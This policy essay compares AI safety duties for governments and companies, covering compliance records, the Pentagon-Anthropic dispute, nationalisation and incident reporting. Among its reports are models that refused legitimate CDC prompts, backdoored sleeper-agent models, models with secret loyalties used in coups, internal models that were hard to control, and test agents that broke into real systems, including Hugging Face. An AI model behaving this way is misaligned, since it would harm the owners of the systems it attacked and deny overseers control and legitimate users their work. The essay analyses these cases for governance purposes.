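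During the Cold War, the urgent need for weapons led the Department of Energy to put production ahead of safety, according to a Library of Congress history cited in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). By the late 1980s, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made politicians less willing to trust the department. In June 1989, federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, looking for environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. The department had supervised Rockwell throughout but was not a defendant.

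Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an independent agency to give the energy secretary "advice and recommendations", in the words of the Library of Congress' *DNFSB* (2009). The president appoints its five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. The Board has about 110 staff, including inspectors stationed at the largest sites. The law entitles them to prompt access to the facilities, people and information they need.

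The Board can't issue binding rules or fines. It publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary has to reply in writing, which makes them harder to ignore. In January 2024, for example, it issued a recommendation about moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, where the laboratory had not properly analysed accidents such as a truck going over a cliff. In the 2024 financial year, it also sent the department 20 letters about safety problems, and half of the letters required a response.

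The same year it created the Board, Congress let the department fine contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. But it exempted several non-profit laboratory operators, including the University of Chicago, which ran Argonne. Congress did not end that exemption for new contracts until 2005.

These reforms clearly opened the weapons sites to more outside scrutiny. The Board publishes its inspectors' weekly reports, so the public can read about problems that the department would once have handled privately. The effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Several of the most dangerous plants stopped production around the time the Board began work, so a fall in accidents would not show that the Board caused it.

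The Board's influence also depends on the department's cooperation. In 2018 the department issued an order that limited the Board's access to information. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of the restrictions had no basis in law. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and the two agencies later signed an agreement about access.

The Board is again having trouble getting information. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the Board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 about information it could not get, including unredacted reports by senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous work, and operational databases.

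Presidents can weaken the Board by leaving seats empty. In January 2025 it fell to two members, one short of a quorum. GAO warned that with only one member, the Board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an article on the campaign site nuclear-news, reports that the Board was down to one member by August 2026 and blames both parties for not filling the vacancies. The Board's inspectors can still write reports, but the Board cannot turn them into formal recommendations.

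The department that has been restricting the Board's access also runs the Genesis Mission. An AI inspector modelled on the Board would need qualified staff, legal rights of access and a way to enforce those rights. Ideally the inspector would also have a fixed term and a deputy who could take over automatically, so that a vacancy would not stop the work.

### How agencies have done on AI

US agencies had a poor early record of following federal AI rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2020 told most of them to publish inventories of their AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined that order and two other federal AI laws in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements from public information. Nearly half the agencies they checked had not published an inventory, including some that were demonstrably using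 machine learning.

The inventories that did appear were often unreliable. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of those agencies had provided complete information. In another audit, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was not AI.

Agencies have reported far more uses since then. The growth reflects both wider use of AI and better reporting, but the total alone isn't enough to separate the two. Most entries for 2025 still don't describe how the agency obtained or developed the tool. These gaps aren't necessarily all violations, because agencies may not have had to provide that information for every entry, particularly for projects they had only started planning.

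It is harder to tell whether agencies follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI in M-25-21. The 2025 inventory covers a period before the 3 April 2026 deadline, and an agency that says it has assessed a system hasn't necessarily assessed it well. WIRED reported in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, in the inventory as high-impact and already in use, but had not finished its impact assessment. The agency still had time to meet the deadline, so it may not have broken the rules. But officers were already using the app on people, and an assessment is supposed to identify problems before that happens.

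British departments were also slow to publish transparency records, which became mandatory in February 2024. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the change. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The number has grown since, but it was low given how many public bodies already used AI. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses each. Some of those tools would not have needed a record because they didn't deal with the public or influence significant decisions about people.

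Canada has had its assessment rule for longer, but it also seems to have published few assessments. In 2024 researchers at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools, most of them federal, that public bodies in Canada had used or considered. At the time, the federal government had published fewer than 20 assessments. In November 2025 it released its own register of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions.

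Dividing the number of assessments by the number of systems would understate compliance, because the directive exempts many systems. A fair calculation would count only the systems that needed an assessment, but departments largely decide for themselves which those are, so a system wrongly left out would not lower a department's compliance rate.

### How companies have done

The best-studied AI rule for private companies is New York City's Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify the people being screened. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

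For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports, representing less than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices. Again, this isn't a compliance rate, because the law applies only when a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't qualify, and outsiders can't see the reasoning. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because a missing report could mean that the employer broke the law, had no such tool or considered itself exempt.

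The city's own inspectors did not find out much more. In the first two years of enforcement, the city received only two complaints about these tools, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The 17 are unproven, but the difference shows how much an apparently good record can depend on who is checking. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most problems.

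The evidence on the largest AI developers covers voluntary promises as well as law. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping promises made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, but that could reflect secrecy rather than poor protection, since good security may be partly invisible to outsiders.

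Companies have also missed their own deadlines. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not release it until August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, a few weeks before it published a model card. Google called the first release experimental, but the public could already use it. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed some of the criteria.

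SB 53 has made some of these practices compulsory in California since January 2026. Anthropic published a framework for the law before it took effect. In February, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models also capable of long-range autonomy. The dispute shows a weakness in a law that relies on companies' own standards, since the company that must follow the framework also writes it and can be the first to interpret unclear passages.

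Official figures will take longer, because California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymous summaries of the incident reports it receives until January 2027. The count of undisclosed incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't measure compliance with SB 53, because the law requires reports to the state, not the public, and only for incidents that meet its narrow definition.

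In Europe, companies can use the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among those that signed soon after its publication in July 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and signing doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises. Because the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, the code's first year is better evidence of companies' intentions than of how they respond to enforcement.

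### What can be compared

| Evidence | Bodies checked | Result | Financial penalty | Why it isn't a compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventories, GAO, 2023 | 20 federal agencies | 5 complete | None | Counts agencies' entries, not uses they left out |
| UK transparency records, January 2025 | Central government | 33 records | None | Number of tools that needed a record is unknown |
| Canadian assessments, 2024 | Federal departments | Fewer than 20 | None | Many systems were exempt |
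| New York hiring law, student investigators, 2024 | 391 employers | 18 audit reports | $500 to $1,500 per violation | Number of employers covered by the law is unknown |
| New York hiring law, state auditors, 2025 | 32 companies | At least 17 potential violations | $500 to $1,500 per violation | One company could have several violations |
| White House commitments, 2025 | 16 AI companies | Average a little over 50% | None | Measures public disclosure of voluntary promises |

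These results don't support a ranking of the two sectors, because publishing an inventory is different from hiring an independent auditor, and the bodies that checked compliance used different methods. New York's employers performed poorly despite possible fines, but the fines were small and the city rarely looked for violations. Agencies faced no fines, although auditors and legislators could embarrass them.

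Governments are also easier to check in some ways. GAO can demand records from most federal agencies, journalists can use freedom of information laws, and researchers can criticise what agencies list in their public AI inventories. Nobody publishes a list of every AI tool that private employers use. Military and intelligence agencies are harder to check because they keep much of their AI out of public inventories. A comparison based on known failures would therefore make civilian agencies look worse than companies, the military and intelligence agencies.

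In both sectors, when a rule lets an organisation decide whether its own AI is covered, outsiders find few documents and can't tell why. A law could fix this by requiring organisations to record each decision that a system is exempt, and by giving an auditor access to a random sample of those decisions. Auditing 100 exemptions at agencies and 100 at companies would reveal more than another count of published assessments.

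To compare public and private compliance fairly, researchers need bodies of both kinds that do the same work under the same rule, as Konisky and Teodoro had with water utilities. Few AI rules have allowed such a comparison so far. The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to both sectors, but researchers can't generalize about public developers from Apertus alone, because its leaders chose openness as a goal from the start.

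Europe should provide better evidence after 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin. A ministry and a manufacturer that use the same recruitment software will both have to follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs. Researchers could compare how well each does this, leaving aside the assessment and registration duties that apply only to the ministry. They would have to allow for differences in fines between countries, but they could also study countries that fine ministries as heavily as they fine companies, to see whether the prospect of a fine makes public bodies more careful.

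## Who should carry the heavier duty when a few bodies hold the strongest AI?

Governments and frontier developers don't have the same AI, so they can't be compared as fairly as a ministry and a manufacturer that use the same recruitment software. Companies hold nearly all the strongest AI today, which is a reason to give them the heaviest duties. If a government took over frontier development, that reason would apply to it instead, and it would also have an army and a police force.

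### Where the strongest AI is

Governments and universities used to run many of the leading AI computers, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 each year, and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. If those rates continued, the public share would fall from 20% in 2025 to about 14% in 2026 and 10% in 2027.

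Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But companies can train the best models without owning all the chips they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity. The top laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though Epoch AI expects that their share could grow a lot within a few years. Capacity is also concentrated by country. About 72% of what has been added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

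Public research budgets are small compared with what leading AI companies spend on computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The US Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds most of the national laboratories' basic research, gets roughly $8 billion a year. Argonne's planned Solstice machine, with 100,000 chips, could train a frontier model, but xAI has planned 550,000 chips of a similar generation for a single site in Memphis.

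Governments therefore depend heavily on company models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrates this dependence. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. When President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using it, the departments of State and the Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several others did so within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on it. In 2025, the safety settings of the ordinary commercial version had hindered work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by causing Claude to refuse some of the agency's prompts, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

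The models that companies sell may not be their strongest. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Estimates of who holds the strongest AI are probably out of date if they rely on public models, though outsiders can't tell from employees' accounts how large the gap is.

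Dangerous capabilities also spread more widely than chips do. Bogaart and her colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone who can rent a few chips can run such a model, so a law aimed only at the few leading developers would miss some serious threats.

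### Duties that follow capability

The developer of a dangerous model knows it best, can change how it behaves, and can usually afford to test it. This argument implies that the law should base duties on what a model can do, regardless of who built it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using the amount of computing power in a training run as an early, rough warning of what a model might be able to do. Regulators often learn a model's capabilities only after it has been trained, by which time a thief could have copied it. A developer planning a very large training run would have to notify the government first. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval before starting. Only a few developers train such models, each only once or twice a year, so the rules would affect almost no one else.

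At present, a capability rule would cover almost the same developers as a regime that is stricter on companies. But if a public body trained a frontier model, a capability rule would apply to it immediately, while New York's act, which covers only nongovernmental developers, would not. A capability rule also has to cover models that developers never release, because the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never released.

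A second argument for putting duties on developers comes from a mathematical model of how companies divide safety work. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a colleague modelled a developer that sells a general-purpose AI model to a company that adapts it for a particular market. They found that a weak safety rule that binds only the adapting company can leave the product less safe than no rule at all. One of the three explains the results in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*.

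Here is how that could happen, with invented figures. Without any rule, the developer does 6 units of safety work and its customer does 3, for a total of 9. A new law then requires the customer to bring the finished product up to 8 units. The developer knows the customer must make up any shortfall, so it does only 3 units and leaves the other 5 to the customer. The customer does more than before, but the total drops from 9 to 8. In the researchers' model, well-chosen requirements on both companies avoid this drop and sometimes leave both better off.

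Most rules that are stricter for government bind agencies that deploy AI, so they resemble the rule that backfires. OpenAI seems unlikely to cut its testing because Canadian departments must fill in a questionnaire, since those departments are a small part of its business. The risk is more realistic for suppliers that sell mainly to governments, such as the specialist firms that serve British councils.

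### When the holder also has an army

The other powers held by whoever has the model also matter, and the capability argument leaves them out. A government can inspect, sue or shut down a company that has a dangerous model. But if the government has the model, the rules apply to the body that would normally enforce them.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate and compare the risks of a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and control it globally, and a "light-touch" world much like the present one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide.

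| Risk | Light-touch private development | US National Project |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | High | High |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in | Medium | High |

These are judgements, not measurements, and Barnett and Scher reject both options. According to the table, a state project could keep its models away from criminals better than competing companies can, but it would make war and authoritarian rule more likely.

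The most detailed account of the authoritarian risk is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow illegal orders and officials had to keep the state running, so the attempt failed if enough of them refused. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could remove that protection.

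A president or general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, leaving few humans to refuse orders.

Somebody who controls a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in every test, the army would install it in its drones or command systems, and it would later act on that loyalty. If developers use that model to help train the next one, the loyalty might pass to its successor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental support for the first of these risks. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

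A small group could have exclusive access to a model that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons. The group could use this advantage to gain power step by step, and its opponents would have no comparable model to help them notice or respond.

Only people who already command soldiers and officials can easily use the first method. Company leaders can use the other two, in some ways more easily, because they control training and can use a new model before anyone outside knows it exists. A chief executive would still need force. He could subvert the military's AI, support a politician in return for influence, or try to build an armed force of robots and drones, which would require factories and be hard to hide. If a government ran its own frontier project, the same few people could use all three methods.

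All this is a forecast, and today's AI can't replace an army. Much of what the Forethought paper recommends would be sensible anyway. Developers should forbid their models to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own leaders, and should have outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They should also share their strongest models with several institutions, so that no group has sole access. Governments should limit their own uses of AI by law and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

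Existing assessment duties barely address these questions. If a chief executive directed a model to help with a coup, that might not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the model would remain under human control. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not cover a coup, but it could cover a government that gradually dismantles checks on its power, if it makes each step legal.

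### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice showed that it could exert considerable control over a frontier developer without owning it. The first dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

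Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

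After Anthropic refused, the president told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, said the letter he received affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later accepted in court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

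The Pentagon used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to go to two courts.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on government purchasing |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: court declines to suspend it |
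| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum suggesting that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, but the government no longer maintained that the company had the access to do so. A day after the designation, the memorandum's author had emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

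The appeals court deferred much more to the government. In April it was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it held in September that the secretary had not exceeded his powers under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

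In late November, Anthropic was still on one blacklist but off another. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, the original subject of the dispute. The limits on these uses existed only in a contract, and the government could put great pressure on the other party to drop them. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected leaders should make military decisions, but that is a reason for Congress to set the limits rather than for having no limits.

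The court record also shows why duties on the company can't replace duties on the government. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. If the model picked the wrong target, Anthropic might never find out, so only the Pentagon could report it. NSPM-11's contract terms now bar suppliers from disabling a system without the government's approval.

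### The June restriction

In the second dispute, the government controlled who could use a model. Citing national security and cybersecurity, it issued export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, according to Fast Company Middle East. By November a newer version, Fable 5.2, held the record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

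The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on such controls, exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules that let courts set aside arbitrary agency action. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would struggle to use several of the arguments that worked for Anthropic in California. The government can therefore act quickly against a dangerous model, but a company has little protection if officials act for a bad reason.

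The control also had limited reach. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its weights, which an American order to Anthropic could not prevent. The export power can restrain companies but hardly restrains the state, because no equivalent rule would take a model away from a US government laboratory whose own cleared staff were using it.

### Who should own frontier AI?

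Some people would settle the matter by nationalizing the companies. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist on the left, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and says society can't leave it to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. After some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriating a dangerous industry that is embedding itself in the "Security State".

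He is right that a very few unelected people now make decisions that affect everyone. He is less fair to Anthropic when he writes that it thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. A threshold like that determines when a special rule for catastrophes takes effect, and other laws still apply below it.

Nationalisation would also face legal obstacles. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and investors valued OpenAI alone at $1.25 trillion in November.

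The main problem for safety duties is that the states' frontier laws would probably stop applying to the company as soon as it became publicly owned. The strongest models would move from a lightly regulated sector to one with almost no binding rules on training them. Anyone who shares Ackerman's worry about the security state therefore has reason to want strict public-sector duties in force before the government takes over, while it still has to ask Congress for something.

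Partial ownership has more political support. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. President Trump told reporters on 5 June that a "partnership" with the companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) criticises plans that reportedly included a 5% stake in OpenAI.

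A government that owned part of an AI company could lose money by regulating it. Suppose a new testing requirement delayed OpenAI's next model and cut the company's value by 10%, or $125 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $6.25 billion, and one with half of them would lose $62.5 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear power. Under the Supreme Court's Amtrak decision, a government that permanently appointed most of a company's directors might also make that company subject to the Constitution, while a 5% stake would not.

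In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full public ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and public stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". He thinks both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that markets discover which ideas work because many companies try different ones, whereas under public ownership officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also fears for free speech, since AI is a communications technology. He prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply generally.

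That seems to support the same rules for a company and a laboratory. Thierer's argument about competition is weaker for frontier models than for most software, because so few companies can afford to train them. But if the worry is a coup, several independent developers are still better than one, since rivals can detect each other's tricks and a government can buy from more than one. The June restriction also suggests that officials don't need to own shares in a developer to decide which models the public may use.

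Belfield proposes a middle option in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at highly secure sites. He argues that this would be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one country. The partners would watch one another, making it harder for a single leader to take control of the models. An international agency would check that member countries regulate frontier AI properly, and countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips.

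The project would be both public and private, so laws that depend on that distinction would apply to it unpredictably. Its founding agreement would need to set out its duties. Belfield also wants the international agency to both promote access to AI and monitor safety, a dual role uncomfortably like the one Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission. Putting all frontier training in one project would also remove the outside competitors who might notice if something went wrong.

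Ackerman's weapon of mass destruction and Belfield's international agency both borrow from nuclear history. Officials do too: in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy. A nuclear weapon is never released to the public and does its damage when a leader orders its use, whereas a company's model usually does its damage after release, when one of millions of users turns it to a harmful purpose. If she is right, guarding a frontier model like a bomb would address theft but not misuse by people with ordinary access, so duties to monitor use and report incidents have to continue long after training, whether the developer is public or private.

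She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide largely alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Lawmakers could similarly require a second, independent approval before anyone releases a very dangerous frontier model or connects it to weapons. A regulator could give that approval for a company's model, but approval for a government project would have to come from someone the president can't dismiss.

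## Should the answer differ for assessment, transparency and incident reporting?

An independent approver could judge a model only from what its developer had tested, disclosed and reported. Public or private ownership affects some of these duties more than others. For example, a company and a national laboratory have different reasons for keeping test results secret, but the same test for dangerous chemistry works for both.

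### Harm to individuals and catastrophic risk

When a system helps to make decisions about people, the risk to them depends on how it is used. If a language model leaves a doctor's letter out of its summary of a disability claim, the claimant may lose months of income, whether the claim is with a benefits office or a private insurer. Each has to measure its own error rate because their claimants and paperwork differ. A rule that assigned this assessment by ownership alone would miss the insurer, though legislators like to use ownership because agencies are easy to identify.

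Whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent depends mostly on its training, and doesn't change when another agency buys it. The developer should therefore test for this once. If the test cost $2 million and 30 agencies each repeated it, they would spend $60 million to learn what the developer already knew. The main exception is a buyer that changes what the model can do. A laboratory that fine-tunes the model on unpublished chemical reactions, or connects it to equipment that can carry them out, should test it again, whether the laboratory is run by the state or a drug company.

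State laboratories do differ from companies in one respect, which is that their work may call for a model with dangerous abilities. The NNSA maintains nuclear weapons, so it may want a model with detailed knowledge of how to design them. A company's public chatbot with the same knowledge would fail the company's own safety test. An assessor at the NNSA would have to accept the ability and concentrate on who can use the model, how easily a spy could steal its weights, and whether a copy could end up on an unclassified network. A company should answer the same questions about a dangerous model that it keeps in-house, so the difference affects the standard for passing more than the duty itself.

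Ownership also affects who can check the answers. The NNSA has classified knowledge that companies lack, while a company can bring in outside testers without waiting for security clearances. Both still need a reviewer who didn't build the model.

### Trade secrets and classified information

Companies and governments can both withhold information about a model, but under different rules.

| | Trade secret | Classified information |
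|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The owner's competitive advantage | National security |
| Basic test | The information is valuable because it is secret, and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security |
| Who makes the claim | The company | An authorised official |
| Who can overrule it | Courts, legislatures and regulators with legal authority | The president, the agency that classified it or an appeals panel of officials; courts can, but seldom do |

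A company has no general right to withhold information from a regulator just because the information is a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a federal agency disclosing its safety data. The US Supreme Court held that a company has no claim to compensation if it submitted the data knowing that the law allowed the agency to disclose it. The government might have to pay if it had promised confidentiality. A legislature can therefore require AI companies to disclose test results, as long as it makes this clear from the start.

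Classification is harder to challenge from outside. The executive order that governs it forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials applying the rule are often the ones who might be embarrassed. Judges can review a classification when someone sues for a document, but they usually defer to the agency's account of the danger of releasing it.

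The usual split between company and state secrets doesn't apply to nuclear weapons design. The Atomic Energy Act restricts such information no matter who produces it, so a company couldn't publish a new warhead design that its model generated.

Usually only part of what the public needs to know is secret. A laboratory could often disclose that it had trained a large model, who had assessed it and how many serious incidents it had reported, without revealing what information about warheads the model contains. The laboratory would give the secret details to someone with clearance.

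One candidate is an inspector general, who audits and investigates a federal department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general have broad rights to see records and can hire experts with security clearances. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must tell Congress why. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and proper reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

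A legislative committee is harder for a president to remove. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records for its investigation of the agency's torture of prisoners. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, but most of the 6,700-page full report is still classified. The investigation shows that a committee can get secret evidence and tell the public what it found. However, it took more than five years, which is too slow for fast-changing AI models, and CIA staff improperly searched the committee's computers during that time.

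Companies have started voluntarily using something like a cleared reviewer. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and to staff permitted to share confidential information, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing the transcripts for METR led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. But a company can decline to renew such an arrangement, so making the access permanent would require a statute.

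### Freedom of information

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. No equivalent law covers companies, so a journalist can request NOAA's test results for a weather model but not Google DeepMind's. If Google gave its results to an agency, the journalist could request the agency's copy, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It also exempts classified documents.

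Public-records law is harder to apply to contractors. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data did not become agency records just because the government had paid for the research. Records at a contractor-run laboratory such as Argonne may still be open to requests if the contract makes them government property, so a request could cover some documents in an office but not others. State universities generally come under state records laws, many of which exempt unpublished research from disclosure.

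Freedom of information law is one of the better arguments for extra transparency duties on companies, since the public can already use it to get some of an agency's records. But requesters have to know what to ask for, and a request about a classified project may produce nothing. In that case the public knows less about the government laboratory than about a company that has to publish a safety framework. SB 53 also exempts companies' incident reports to the state from California's public records law, which encourages candour but leaves the public dependent on the state's anonymised summaries.

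### Learning from somebody else's accident

There is less reason to vary incident reporting by ownership, because developers use similar methods and can learn from each other's failures. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to Fortune (2026). By 30 July 2026, Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and disclosed the three break-ins it found.

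A fourth incident, found in August, dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. A government laboratory that bought its tests from that partner could easily have had the same problem. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at once and warned others, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, although the two companies' technical failures were different.

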